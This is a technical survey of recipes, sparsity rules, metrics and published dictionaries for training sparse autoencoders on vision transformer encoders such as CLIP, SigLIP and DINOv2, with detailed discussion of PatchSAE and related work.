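# Training sparse autoencoders on image encoders: recipes, architectures and open tools

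## How a sparse autoencoder is trained on an image encoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a shallow neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger, already trained network. It converts each activation vector into a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the vector from the nonzero ones. Each number in the list is called a latent and has a fixed direction in activation space, called its atom. Together, the atoms form the dictionary. Researchers hope that each atom will represent something a person can name, such as a dog's nose or the colour yellow. Single neurons mostly don't, because they respond to several unrelated things.

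Sparse autoencoders descend from sparse coding. One of the founding results of sparse coding was a dictionary that Bruno Olshausen and David Field learned from natural images in 1996. Interpretability researchers began using sparse autoencoders on language models around 2023, and soon after on image encoders, the networks that turn a picture into vectors. They adopted most of the training recipes from text with few changes, and much of the practical work since has tested which of them suit images.

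### Patches, tokens and three encoders

The image encoders are mostly vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts an image of W by H pixels into N = WH/P² patches of P by P pixels and turns each patch into a vector, called a patch token. At the usual 224 by 224 pixels and P = 16, there are 14 × 14 = 196 patch tokens. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the design, adds one more vector that belongs to no patch, the class token, and uses its final state to represent the whole image. Averaging the patch tokens worked about as well in that paper with a suitable learning rate, so the class token, a convention inherited from text models, is not necessary, and some encoders, such as SigLIP, omit it.

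Most people attach an SAE to the residual stream, the running vector for each token to which every transformer layer adds its output. The most common encoder, ViT-B/16, has 12 layers, 197 tokens per image including the class token, and a residual stream of 768 numbers per token.

OpenAI trained CLIP to place an image's vector close to the vector of its caption and far from those of other captions. Google trained SigLIP for the same matching task, with a loss that scores each image–caption pair separately. Meta trained DINOv2 on images alone, by having one copy of the network reproduce another copy's output for a different view of the same image.

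### The autoencoder and its sparsity rule

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, set out equations for language models that Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, carry over to CLIP almost unchanged:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

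Here x is the activation vector, z is the code and x̂ is the reconstruction. The bias b_pre moves the origin to the middle of the data, so the latents only need to describe how a token differs from the typical one. The columns of W_dec are the atoms, and x̂ is b_pre plus a sum of the atoms weighted by the latents. Training lowers the reconstruction loss ‖x − x̂‖².

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes older methods that minimise the same error under different constraints. K-means allows one atom per vector, principal component analysis requires orthogonal atoms, and non-negative matrix factorisation forbids negative numbers. Unlike these methods, an SAE computes its code in a single pass through an encoder, so it can learn by gradient descent on batches and handle hundreds of millions of vectors. On four vision models, Fel and colleagues got lower error from SAEs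 than from two variants of matrix factorisation at the same sparsity.

Reconstruction loss alone does not make the code sparse. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, trained one SAE on CLIP's class token with no sparsity pressure. The reconstruction error was zero to four decimal places, but about 17,570 latents were active on each token. Training therefore needs a way to limit the number of active latents, and four rules are in common use.

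The oldest way to make the code sparse combines a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, with an L1 penalty, so that the loss becomes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ∑|zᵢ|. The coefficient λ sets the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity. In the same set of runs, a λ of 8 × 10⁻⁵ left about 29 latents active, and a λ ten times larger left between five and six.

L1 shrinks activations because it penalises their size as well as their presence. Suppose x − b_pre is a single atom of unit length at strength a. The loss is then (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2, so the best code understates a by λ/2. All the later rules try to avoid this shrinkage. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, describe a related problem in the encoder. Before the ReLU, a latent's value is high when its feature is present, and low but not always negative when it is absent. A plain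 ReLU lets the small positive values through as false positives. Lowering the bias removes them, but also lowers every true activation by the same amount.

Training can also lower the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction or the number of active latents, by shrinking the encoder weights and enlarging the decoder weights to match. The standard way to prevent this is to hold every atom at unit length or to weight each latent in the penalty by the length of its atom.

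TopK drops the penalty and trains on reconstruction error alone. It keeps the k largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero, so the user picks the sparsity directly and no penalty shrinks the latents it keeps. Its weakness is that every token gets k latents, whether it shows a plain wall or a crowded street. Gao and colleagues also found that such an SAE overfits to its k. If one lets somewhat more latents through after training, the error improves a little and then gets much worse. TopK remains a common starting point in vision, and *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) keeps its hard limit but adds two sparsity terms that act on the latents before the selection.

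BatchTopK, introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024), relaxes the limit by keeping the n × k largest activations across a batch of n tokens, so each token uses k latents only on average. In a dictionary for GPT-2 Small, an early language model, some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. A token's code therefore depends on which other tokens are in its batch. To remove that dependence after training, Bussmann and colleagues average the smallest activation kept in each batch over a number of batches and use the result as a fixed threshold. BatchTopK also compares raw activations across tokens, so a token with a long vector can use more of the n × k latents, which matters for encoders whose token vectors differ greatly in length.

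JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold θᵢ, leaves values above it unchanged and sets the rest to zero. The penalty is λ times the number of active latents, so it limits that number directly. The thresholds are hard to train because the loss is flat in θᵢ except where it jumps, so ordinary gradients are zero. However, Rajamanoharan and colleagues noticed that the loss averaged over the data does have a slope. Raising the threshold slightly switches off the activations right at it, and each one switched off adds some reconstruction error but lowers the penalty by λ. They estimate the net effect from the activations within a narrow window around θᵢ. The estimate is noisy if the window is too narrow and biased if it is too wide. Both the window width and λ therefore need tuning, and the resulting sparsity is known only after training, so this usually takes a sweep over many runs.

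Each of these papers finds that its own rule performs best or close to best. Gao and colleagues rank TopK best overall. Rajamanoharan and colleagues find that JumpReLU matches or slightly beats TopK on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Bussmann and colleagues find that BatchTopK beats both TopK and JumpReLU on GPT-2 Small, but only sometimes beats JumpReLU on the smallest Gemma 2. I would not rely much on these rankings for image encoders, if only because all three comparisons used language models.

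Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that two SAEs that differ only in their random seed can learn substantially different dictionaries. They also note that few comparisons between rules have checked whether the difference between rules is larger than the difference between seeds.

### The numbers that describe a dictionary

The expansion factor is the number of latents divided by the dimension of the activation vector. An expansion factor of 64 on ViT-B/16 gives 64 × 768 = 49,152 latents.

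L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. Zaigrajew and colleagues, however, use the name for the share of latents that are zero, so a score of 0.80 with 6,144 latents means about 1,230 are active. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, warn that the "sparsity" figure in Overcomplete, an open library for training vision dictionaries, measures density, so a higher value means more latents are active.

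Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with the error of always guessing the mean activation x̄:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

A reconstruction score means little without L0, because reconstruction becomes trivial as L0 approaches the dimension of the vector. Even the two numbers together can mislead. In the limiting case described by Gao and colleagues, a dictionary of unlimited size could hold an atom for every possible vector and reconstruct perfectly with one active latent, but reveal nothing about the network.

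A dead latent never or almost never fires, so it wastes space in the dictionary. Without precautions, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die. They reduced this to 7% in their largest dictionary by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding an auxiliary loss that gives dead latents a training signal. Definitions of "dead" vary and do not transfer well to images. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without firing. That is about 51,000 images if all 197 tokens of ViT-B/16 are used, but nearly eight passes through ImageNet, the 1.28 million labelled photographs on which most vision dictionaries are trained, if only the class token is used. Barez and colleagues mention a firing rate below 0.01% as another possible cut-off, which for class tokens means firing on fewer than 129 ImageNet images.

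### One run from start to finish

The first decision is which of the encoder's activations to train on. For PatchSAE, Lim and colleagues used the residual stream of CLIP's ViT-B/16 after layer 11 of 12 and kept every token, including the class token and all 196 patch tokens. Zaigrajew and colleagues used only CLIP's final pooled vector, one per image. Training on patch tokens lets researchers see where in an image a latent fires, while using one vector per image leaves far fewer activations to process.

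The figures in the table are calculated for one pass over ImageNet's training images at 224 by 224 pixels, with activations stored at two bytes per number and batches of 4,096 vectors.

| Encoder and tokens | Tokens per image | Training vectors | Storage | Steps per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, class token only | 1 | 1.28 million | 2 GB | 313 |
| ViT-B/32, all tokens | 50 | 64 million | 98 GB | 15,600 |
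| ViT-B/16, all tokens | 197 | 252 million | 388 GB | 61,600 |
| ViT-L/14, all tokens | 257 | 329 million | 674 GB | 80,400 |

The class tokens for all of ImageNet fit in a laptop's memory, but the full set of ViT-B/16 tokens needs a large disk. The alternative is to run the encoder again during training and store nothing. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), an open toolkit for vision models, supports both options. Storing activations saves time, and recomputing them saves memory. Fel and colleagues report training for 50 epochs on up to 250 million tokens per epoch, which is about the size of the ViT-B/16 set, for a total of up to 12.5 billion vectors.

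The next step is to normalise the activations. Zaigrajew and colleagues subtract the mean and multiply by a constant that brings the average length of a vector to the square root of its dimension. The scale affects how strongly λ enforces sparsity. If every activation grows by a factor c, the squared error grows by c² but the L1 penalty only by c, so the penalty's weight relative to the error falls by a factor of c. A λ copied from a paper that scaled its data differently will therefore have a different effect, and the window in JumpReLU has the same problem.

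The vectors then need shuffling, because a batch of 4,096 ViT-B/16 tokens read in order would come from just 21 images, and each gradient step would reflect only what those images show.

The training procedure is ordinary. Lim and colleagues start the decoder bias at the geometric median of the data, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors, and raise the learning rate to 4 × 10⁻⁴ over the first 500 steps. With 49,152 latents, the two weight matrices hold 75 million parameters, nearly as many as the 86 million in the encoder under study. The best settings depend on the sparsity rule. For CLIP, Zaigrajew and colleagues chose a learning rate ten times higher for TopK than for ReLU with L1. The settings also depend on which tokens are used for training. Joseph and colleagues use a warm-up of 200 steps, which is negligible in a run of 61,600 steps but would take up nearly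 two thirds of a single pass over class tokens. One remedy is to make many passes over the data. Zaigrajew and colleagues train for 30 epochs on the images of CC3M, a set of about three million captioned web pictures.

The last steps are to measure L0, explained variance and the share of dead latents on held-out images, then test whether the encoder still works with the reconstructed activations.

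### Where images differ from text

With a language model, one can interpret a latent by listing the words on which it fires or finding the next words it makes more likely. Joseph and colleagues point out that image patches have no comparable vocabulary. Researchers usually look instead at the images that activate a latent most strongly, which requires combining each image's 197 codes into one. Chiaburu and colleagues take each latent's maximum over the patches, whereas Lim and colleagues count the patches on which it exceeds a threshold.

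The number of tokens per image is also fixed, so a photograph of an empty sky yields 196 patch tokens, as does one of a street market. Many patches therefore carry little information, and giving every patch the same k latents wastes some. Bussmann and colleagues saw the equivalent in text, where BatchTopK gave hardly any latents to the token that marks the start of each passage.

Neighbouring patches also resemble each other, and attention has mixed their contents by the later layers. The 252 million vectors in the table are therefore much less varied than 252 million independent ones would be, and they come from only 1.28 million images. Bussmann and colleagues trained on a billion tokens of text. A ViT-B/16 has to go over the ImageNet images four times to produce that many vectors.

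The last difference is in the final check. With a language model, researchers replace the activations at the chosen layer with their reconstructions and measure how much worse the model predicts the next word. An image encoder doesn't predict words, so Lim and colleagues tested CLIP on zero-shot classification instead, matching each image's vector to the nearest text vector among those of the thousand ImageNet class names. Accuracy was 68.25% with the original activations and 64.82% with PatchSAE's reconstructions. With every latent set to zero, it fell to 0.1%, which is chance.

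PatchSAE loses 3.4 percentage points of accuracy. This figure is more informative than saying it preserves 95% of the accuracy above chance, which understates the loss. By a similar measure, the largest dictionary from Gao and colleagues kept 98.2% of GPT-4's performance, but GPT-4 running on its reconstructions predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

DINOv2 has no text encoder, so it can't do zero-shot classification. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the original vectors, can be run on the reconstructed ones instead. Zaigrajew and colleagues did this with CLIP and found that, for a TopK dictionary with k = 64, the probe made the same prediction from the original and reconstructed vectors on 93% of ImageNet images.

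These substitutes sometimes give conflicting results. Lim and colleagues also measured CLIP's contrastive loss, which is lower when images and texts match better. With the same settings that reduced accuracy by 3.4 points, the reconstructions lowered this loss from 1.962 to 1.885. Joseph and colleagues also saw the model's loss fall with their CLIP and DINO dictionaries at several layers. They suspect that the SAE removes noise from the activations, but have not established the mechanism.

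## The first CLIP dictionaries, trained on ImageNet and on web images

ImageNet and LAION-2B were the two obvious sources of images for training the first CLIP dictionaries, published in 2024. ImageNet was small, clean and already on many researchers' disks. LAION-2B, a list of about two billion captioned images from the web, was closer to the data CLIP models are trained on but took more work to download and process.

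### Fry's ImageNet dictionary

Hugo Fry trained an SAE on ImageNet, using activations from the 22nd of the 24 layers of CLIP's ViT-L/14. According to the documentation of *saev*, an open library for training SAEs on vision transformers, it was the first public SAE of this kind. Fry kept only the class token, so each image gave one vector of 1,024 numbers, and trained 65,536 latents with an L1 penalty. A reader who reran the code expected it to take about a week. ImageNet's class tokens fill less than 3 GB for this encoder, so most of that week would probably be spent running CLIP over the images.

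Fry found latents for concepts well beyond ImageNet's thousand labels, including Italy, the First World War, rain, taxidermy and Harry Potter. A dictionary can evidently learn concepts that have no label, because the photographs contain more than the labelled objects, such as watermarks with Italian web addresses. But ImageNet limits the pictures available for interpreting a latent. The images that activated the Italy latent most strongly included a number of ambulances, and those for the Harry Potter latent included a number of bridges. Fry attributed both to the choice of dataset.

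The dictionary did well on the usual measures. About 26 latents were active per image, explained variance was 86%, and every latent fired at least once in a test on 524,288 images. But the absence of dead latents meant little, because the vast majority fell into a cluster that fired very rarely and on images with no label in common. Their encoder directions were nearly parallel, so thousands of latents were near-copies of one another. Fry retrained with 16,384 latents, a quarter as many, and saw much the same pattern. One image activated 6,458 latents in that smaller dictionary.

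Fry attributed this to the images in ImageNet. Dogs make up 118 of its classes, so a fairly small number of latents may be enough to reconstruct most of CLIP's activations on the dataset. Fry wanted to repeat the run on LAION-400M, a collection of web images, but it was unavailable at the time.

The narrowness of ImageNet may also explain why Fry's reconstructions lowered CLIP's contrastive loss from 1.895 to 1.775. PatchSAE's reconstructions later lowered the loss too. Fry paired each image with the caption "A photo of a" followed by its class name. One reader suggested that CLIP's activations carry information that helps with the 400 million web images it learned from but not with ImageNet, and that a dictionary trained on ImageNet omits this information. Fry guessed that CLIP places similar classes, such as dog breeds, very close together, and that random reconstruction error pushes them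 slightly apart. If either explanation is right, the improvement should disappear when the same dictionary reconstructs varied web images.

Fry offered the dog latents as evidence because they mixed many breeds. Fry measured this mixing with label entropy, which is high when the images that activate a latent have many different labels. The result is partly due to the labels. A latent for dogs in general can spread over 118 classes, while an equally general latent for primates has only 18, so dogs would score higher even if the dictionary represented both groups the same way. It is also unclear why having many dog photographs would produce latents that mix breeds, since ImageNet has roughly 1,300 pictures of each breed, which should favour separate latents. If CLIP hardly separates the breeds, as Fry suspected, a different set of images would not help much.

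### Two dictionaries by Daujotas

In June 2024, *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images* described a dictionary that Gytis Daujotas had trained on ImageNet. Its reconstructions often lost aesthetic detail. In August, Daujotas's *Case Study* (2024) described a similar dictionary trained on 5 million web images from LAION-2B, which Daujotas hoped would supply more latents for style and beauty. Both dictionaries worked on the encoder's final image vector, which has 1,280 numbers. Daujotas used them to edit pictures by changing some latents and passing the altered vector to an image generator.

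| | June 2024 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 1.4 million from ImageNet | 5 million from LAION-2B |
| Latents | 163,840 | 81,920 |
| Images per latent | 9 | 61 |
| Latents that fired | about 58,000 | 60,620 |
| Dead latents | about 65% | about 26% |
| L0 | not given | about 60 |
| Explained variance | 88% | 65% |

The number of live latents is almost the same in both runs, so halving the size of the dictionary could account for the whole fall in the share of dead latents. The August run also used more than three times as many images, which gave rare latents more chances to fire. The comparison therefore doesn't show that web images keep more latents alive.

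Daujotas attributed the lower explained variance to the greater variety of LAION's pictures. The gap is large, since the squared error must have been about three times higher if the web images vary at least as much as ImageNet's. But the comparison is unreliable without the June dictionary's L0. The August dictionary also had half as many latents, and Daujotas picked it from a sweep by looking at pictures of what its latents did, with no target for reconstruction.

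The June dictionary used the encoder ViT-bigG-14, a very large CLIP model trained on LAION-2B. For the August dictionary, Daujotas names a smaller relative, ViT-g-14, but this is probably a slip. Daujotas reports an output of 1,280 numbers both times, which matches ViT-bigG-14, whereas *ViT-g-14*, a training log for another CLIP model of the smaller size, lists 1,024. Both dictionaries also fed the same image generator, Kandinsky 2.2, which accepts vectors from only one kind of encoder.

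The two runs may help explain why Fry's dictionary mixed dog breeds. The June dictionary had latents for individual breeds, including golden retrievers, so training on ImageNet does not by itself merge them. While preparing the August run, Daujotas noticed that sparser dictionaries tend to have more generic latents, and that denser ones split a subject into finer variations. Fry's L0 was 26, less than half of Daujotas's 60. The mixing of breeds may therefore be due as much to sparsity, or to the smaller encoder, as to the images.

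### CLIP-Scope

Fry and Daujotas each used one vector per image. Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal, in *CLIP-Scope*, kept all 257 tokens and released eight SAEs for different layers of a ViT-L/14 that the LAION project had trained on LAION-2B. They took the idea from Gemma Scope, Google's suite of dictionaries for a language model. Each SAE has 65,536 latents, uses TopK with k = 32 and saw 1.2 billion tokens from 4.5 million images, which is about one pass. (They list the expansion factor as 16, but 65,536 latents for 1,024 numbers makes it 64, the same as Fry's.)

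To find out which layers had the clearest latents, they adapted a sorting test from Anthropic. GPT-4o saw the nine strongest images for each of two latents, then a new image that activated only one of them, and had to say which latent it activated. Guessing would score 50%. The test covered only class-token activations. The table also gives the share of latents that fired on the class tokens of at least 10 of 500,000 images.

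| Layer | Explained variance | Latents active on class tokens | Sorting accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 0.1% | – |
| 5 | 67% | 0.3% | – |
| 8 | 64% | 1.1% | – |
| 11 | 67% | 4.2% | 73% |
| 14 | 69% | 7.9% | 74% |
| 17 | 73% | 14.8% | 87% |
| 20 | 71% | 20.4% | 91% |
| 22 | 68% | 15.9% | 86% |

Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal conclude that layer 20 is a reasonable alternative to layer 22, which earlier work had favoured. In their release announcement, *A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders*, they warn that they have shown nothing with much rigour. The five-point lead rests on 500 pairs drawn from 100 latents per layer, so each latent appears in about ten pairs and a few unusually clear ones could shift the score. With only one training run per layer, the effect of the random seed on the order is also unknown. The much larger gap between layers 14 and 17 is more convincing.

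Hardly any latents in these dictionaries are dead by the 10-million-token criterion of Gao and colleagues, but at layer 20 about four in five almost never fire on the class token. The dictionaries were trained on every token, and only one training vector in 257 was a class token, so most latents came to represent patches. That leaves perhaps 13,000 of the 65,536 latents useful for describing whole images.

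Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal also mapped each layer's reconstruction error across the grid of patches and found it lower at the edges than in the middle. They presume that the middle patches hold more information, since photographers tend to put the subject there. TopK allows every patch the same number of active features, which would widen the gap. If their explanation is right, the gap should shrink in pictures with no central subject, such as satellite images. If it remained, the cause would more likely be how the encoder treats positions near the border.

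### What the choice of images changes

An SAE has a limited number of latents, and training allocates them where they reduce the error most. Suppose a concept appears in a share p of the training vectors and adds a component of length a in a direction that no other latent covers. Giving it a latent removes about p·a² from the average squared error. Changing the training images can change how common each concept is, and so its p. If a concept appeared in one picture in 100,000 in both datasets, it would appear about 13 times in ImageNet and 50 times in 5 million web images. Birds and dogs, however, are far more common in ImageNet than on the web. *Line of Sight* (2025), which trains SAEs on a model that handles both images and text, cites earlier evidence that the learned features depend heavily on the dataset.

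*IRIS* (2026) tries to control this frequency effect. It uses small dictionaries of 2,048 latents to find which parts of a vision transformer respond to the orientation of lines. Photographs contain more horizontal and vertical edges than diagonal ones, so an ordinary training set could produce more latents for horizontal and vertical lines. *IRIS* therefore rotates every training photograph by a random angle. It also excludes the experiment's striped test patterns from training, so that the dictionary reflects what the encoder normally computes. Rotating the photographs works somewhat against this aim, since an encoder rarely processes a photograph turned by 50 degrees. The training set has only 256 photographs, from a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

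It is difficult to tell from the three early efforts how hard the activations are to compress. Fry's dictionary and CLIP-Scope's for layer 22 share an encoder design, layer and number of latents, and their L0s are similar, at 26 and 32. Fry's explains 86% of the variance on ImageNet and CLIP-Scope's explains 68% on LAION, a gap in the same direction as the one between Daujotas's two runs. But Fry trained on class tokens and CLIP-Scope mostly on patches, and the two encoders were trained on different data. CLIP-Scope also rescaled the activations with batch normalisation, which brings every dimension to a similar range. Dimensions that barely vary then count as much as the ones that vary most, which alone can change the explained variance considerably.

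*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) trains the same kinds of SAE on CUB, which contains only birds, sorted into 200 species, and on COCO, which contains everyday scenes with many kinds of object. The dictionaries range from 128 to 4,096 latents, and each trains for 50 epochs on features from CLIP's ViT-L/14 or DINOv2. On COCO, the error on test images keeps falling as the dictionary grows, but the larger dictionaries overfit on CUB. The paper attributes this to the dictionaries being too large for such a simple collection.

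CUB is also much smaller than COCO. It has about 6,000 training images and COCO has about 118,000, so the largest dictionary has roughly 1.5 images per latent on CUB and 29 on COCO. An SAE might overfit just as badly on 6,000 images of street scenes. Training on a random 6,000 images from COCO would show whether the overfitting comes from having too few images or too little variety.

The same problem affects the token budgets in *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), which trains separate patch dictionaries for ImageNet, CUB, a collection of car photographs and NABirds, a larger bird collection. The encoders are DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, successors of DINOv2 and SigLIP, and every dictionary has 16,384 latents and a k of 32. ImageNet and NABirds each get 100 million tokens, at 256 per image. That is less than a third of one pass through ImageNet but about 16 passes through NABirds, whose standard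 training split has about 24,000 images. Any difference between the two dictionaries could therefore come from either the subject matter or the repeated images.

Training on specialist images makes most sense when the questions are specialist too. Fry later joined a project that applied an SAE to chest X-rays and assembled radiology reports from descriptions of the active latents. A general web collection contains few X-rays, so by the p·a² argument, training on one would put little pressure on a dictionary to separate one lung condition from another. The CUB result suggests, though, that a small specialist collection cannot support a large dictionary. Measuring reconstruction on held-out images will catch this problem.

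There is a good argument for training a general-use dictionary on the encoder's own data. An SAE can only learn directions that its training images activate, and whatever ImageNet lacks ends up in the reconstruction error. In practice an exact match is often impossible. OpenAI never released CLIP's 400 million pairs, and Zaigrajew and colleagues settled for CC3M. Even CLIP-Scope, whose encoder was trained on the public LAION images with original English captions, took its own images from the part of LAION with captions translated into English. ImageNet remains common, though, and *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) trains its SAEs on a single pass over it.

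*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) finds that SAE latents can help detect images from outside a known distribution. This finding does not show whether the latents still describe such images well, which matters to anyone reusing an ImageNet dictionary on other pictures.

None of these experiments varies only the image source, though such a test would take little compute. One could extract class tokens from 1.28 million ImageNet images and 1.28 million random web images with a single ViT-B/16, about 2 GB per set, and train separate SAEs with identical settings on each set, using several random seeds. Scoring each dictionary on held-out images from both sources would show how much of the gap comes from web images being harder to compress and how much from testing a dictionary on images unlike its training data.

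## PatchSAE and the choice of tokens and layers

Fry and Daujotas described each image with one vector. Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal trained on every token, but used only class tokens to test how clear their latents were. Lim and colleagues, who first posted PatchSAE in December 2024, used patch tokens so that a latent for a dog's nose would also show where the nose is in the image. They took most of their settings from Fry, including a layer close to the output. They switched to the smaller ViT-B/16 because they also planned to study MaPLe, a method for adapting CLIP to new tasks, and MaPLe's released weights are for that encoder. They trained PatchSAE on 2.6 million images, about two passes through ImageNet, or roughly 516 million tokens.

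### From patch activations to a map

PatchSAE encodes each of an image's 197 tokens separately. A latent's activations on the 196 patches, laid out on the 14 by 14 grid, form a map of where it fires, without anyone having to label regions. To display the map, Lim and colleagues multiply each patch's pixels by the latent's activation there, which darkens everything except, for example, the yellow flowers. The map is coarse, since each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. It also shows only which tokens carry a feature. The pixels that caused an activation may lie elsewhere, because attention has moved information between patches many times by layer 11.

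For questions about whole images, Lim and colleagues need one number per latent and image. They get it by counting:

$$a_i[s] = \sum_j \mathbb{1}\big(h_{i,j}[s] > \tau\big)$$

Here h is the activation of latent s on token j of image i, and the threshold τ is 0.2. The latent's score for a class is the sum of its counts over all images of that class.

Counting the patches where a latent fires favours whatever covers the most area. If a sky latent fires at 0.3 on 90 patches and a nose latent fires at 5 on two patches, the sky scores 90 and the nose scores 2. Taking the maximum over patches, as Chiaburu and colleagues do, reverses the order, with 5 for the nose and 0.3 for the sky. The mean over patches falls between these rules, and Lim and colleagues use it to pick the example images for each latent. PatchSAE's example images and image-level codes therefore use different pooling rules, so a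 latent can rank high under one and low under the other.

The threshold also excludes many active latents. An average token has about 149 active latents whose activations sum to 28.3, so the average activation is 0.19, just under τ. If these activations follow the usual pattern for sparse codes, with a few large values and many small ones, the count ignores more than half of the active latents. Applying the rule to a dictionary with a different λ or scaling will require a new threshold.

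The counts identify latents that affect CLIP's predictions. When Lim and colleagues switched off the latents with the highest counts for each class, zero-shot accuracy fell sharply. Switching off random latents had little effect unless they switched off many.

### One setting at a time

Lim and colleagues copied Fry's run, then changed its settings one by one. The last column of the table shows how much the reconstructions lowered CLIP's contrastive loss.

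| Run | Squared error | L0 | Fall in contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, class token, λ = 8 × 10⁻⁵, expansion factor 64 | 0.0026 | 29.5 | 0.157 |
| λ = 0 | 0.0000 | 17,571 | 0.001 |
| λ = 8 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.0069 | 5.6 | 0.163 |
| Expansion factor 32 | 0.0028 | 35.7 | 0.169 |
| Expansion factor 128 | 0.0025 | 28.4 | 0.127 |
| No ghost gradients | 0.0026 | 19.4 | 0.090 |
| Decoder bias starts at the mean | 0.0027 | 32.5 | 0.166 |
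| ViT-B/16, class token | 0.0009 | 25.2 | 0.082 |
| ViT-B/16, all tokens, layer 11 (PatchSAE) | 0.0025 | 148.6 | 0.077 |
| The same, layer 8 | 0.0010 | 182.1 | 0.029 |
| The same, layer 5 | 0.0007 | 299.0 | 0.000 |
| The same, layer 2 | 0.0005 | 243.0 | – |

The contrastive loss of the unmodified ViT-L/14 varies from 1.753 to 1.927 across runs, although no SAE setting can affect it. The runs must have used different test images, so small differences in the last column mean little.

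Several settings have little effect. Enlarging the dictionary from an expansion factor of 32 to 128 lowers the error by about a tenth. Initializing the decoder bias at the mean instead of the geometric median changes almost nothing.

Ghost gradients, a forerunner of the auxiliary loss, give dead latents a training signal by having them predict the current reconstruction error. The run without them reached the same error with a third fewer active latents. However, the comparison doesn't include the number of dead latents, which ghost gradients are meant to reduce, so it doesn't settle which run was better.

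The choice of tokens has a much larger effect. Moving from class tokens to all tokens on ViT-B/16 raised L0 almost sixfold and nearly tripled the error. Some of this increase could come from scale, if the patch vectors are longer than the class tokens. Differences in vector length could also affect the comparison between the two encoders. However, patches do seem harder to compress. With the number of active latents fixed at 128, the SAEs in *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) explain 99.3% of the variance for class tokens and 94.7% for patches, though most latents in the class-token dictionary are dead.

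Training on all tokens also puts more of the dictionary to use. In both ViT-B/16 dictionaries, Lim and colleagues found one cluster of latents that fire rarely and weakly, much like the cluster that troubled Fry, and another of latents that fire often and strongly. The second cluster was denser in the dictionary trained on all tokens.

### Later recipes

Later recipes differ mostly in which tokens they keep. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the class tokens of a ViT-L/14 with 336-by-336-pixel inputs. They trained for 100,000 steps of 4,096 vectors each, or about 320 passes over ImageNet's class tokens.

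In their steering experiments, Pach and colleagues wanted to change what LLaVA, a chatbot that receives an image as a sequence of CLIP tokens, reports about a picture, so their dictionary had to work on every token in that sequence. The CLIP encoder produces 577 tokens per image, and storing them all for ImageNet would take about 1.5 terabytes. They instead kept two random tokens per image, which take about 5 gigabytes. Neighbouring patches resemble each other, so the sample probably loses much less variety than its size suggests.

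*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), by contrast, trains TopK dictionaries on all tokens (class, patch and register) at every layer of three base-size encoders: CLIP, DINOv2 and a vision transformer trained on labelled images. Each dictionary trains for 50 epochs, which takes 12 to 14 hours on one consumer graphics card.

*From Activation to Intervention* (November 2026) uses separate dictionaries for patch and class tokens. Its patch dictionaries for DINOv3-L/16 and SigLIP2-L/16 use shuffled tokens from the second-to-last layer. For DINOv3, it adds a class-token dictionary on the last layer, which is a quarter as wide and trained on two million tokens, compared with 100 million for ImageNet patches. SigLIP 2 has no class-token dictionary because it lacks an ordinary class token. In the ImageNet patch dictionaries, only 55 of 16,384 latents die for DINOv3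 and 231 for SigLIP 2.

| Dictionary | Tokens | Layer | Latents | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchSAE | all | 11 of 12 | 49,152 | 149 |
| Pach and colleagues, main runs | class token | 11, 17, 22, 23 of 24, and final projection | 768 to 65,536 | 20 |
| Pach and colleagues, steering | two random tokens per image | 22 of 24 | 65,536 | 20 |
| *Residual replacement model* | all, with registers | every layer | varies | varies |
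| *From Activation to Intervention*, patches | patches | second to last | 16,384 | 32 |
| *From Activation to Intervention*, class token | class token | last | 4,096 | 32 |

The class token in the last layer collects its information from the previous layer's patch tokens, so *From Activation to Intervention* can use its two dictionaries together to trace a class-token latent back to the patch latents that drive it. A single dictionary for both kinds of token would have to give most of its latents to patches, as happened in CLIP-Scope.

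### Outlier patches and registers

In many vision transformers, a small share of patches, usually in plain background, have vectors with much larger norms than the rest. The encoder appears to use these outlier patches to store information about the whole image. Some newer encoders have register tokens, extra tokens that correspond to no patch and can store this information instead.

Outliers can dominate the training of an SAE. If 2% of patches have vectors ten times as long as the others, each of those vectors has a squared length a hundred times as large, and together they account for two thirds of the total squared length. A dictionary trained on the raw vectors reduces its loss fastest by learning the outliers first.

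In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) trained BatchTopK dictionaries on four random patches per image from CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP 2 and DeiT3, an encoder trained on labelled images. For DINOv2-base, the dictionary left 3.9% of the variance unexplained over all patches, but only 0.1% on outliers, the patches with unusually long vectors. BatchTopK allows more latents for long vectors, but the outliers used only about seven each, against an average of 29, so they are evidently simple.

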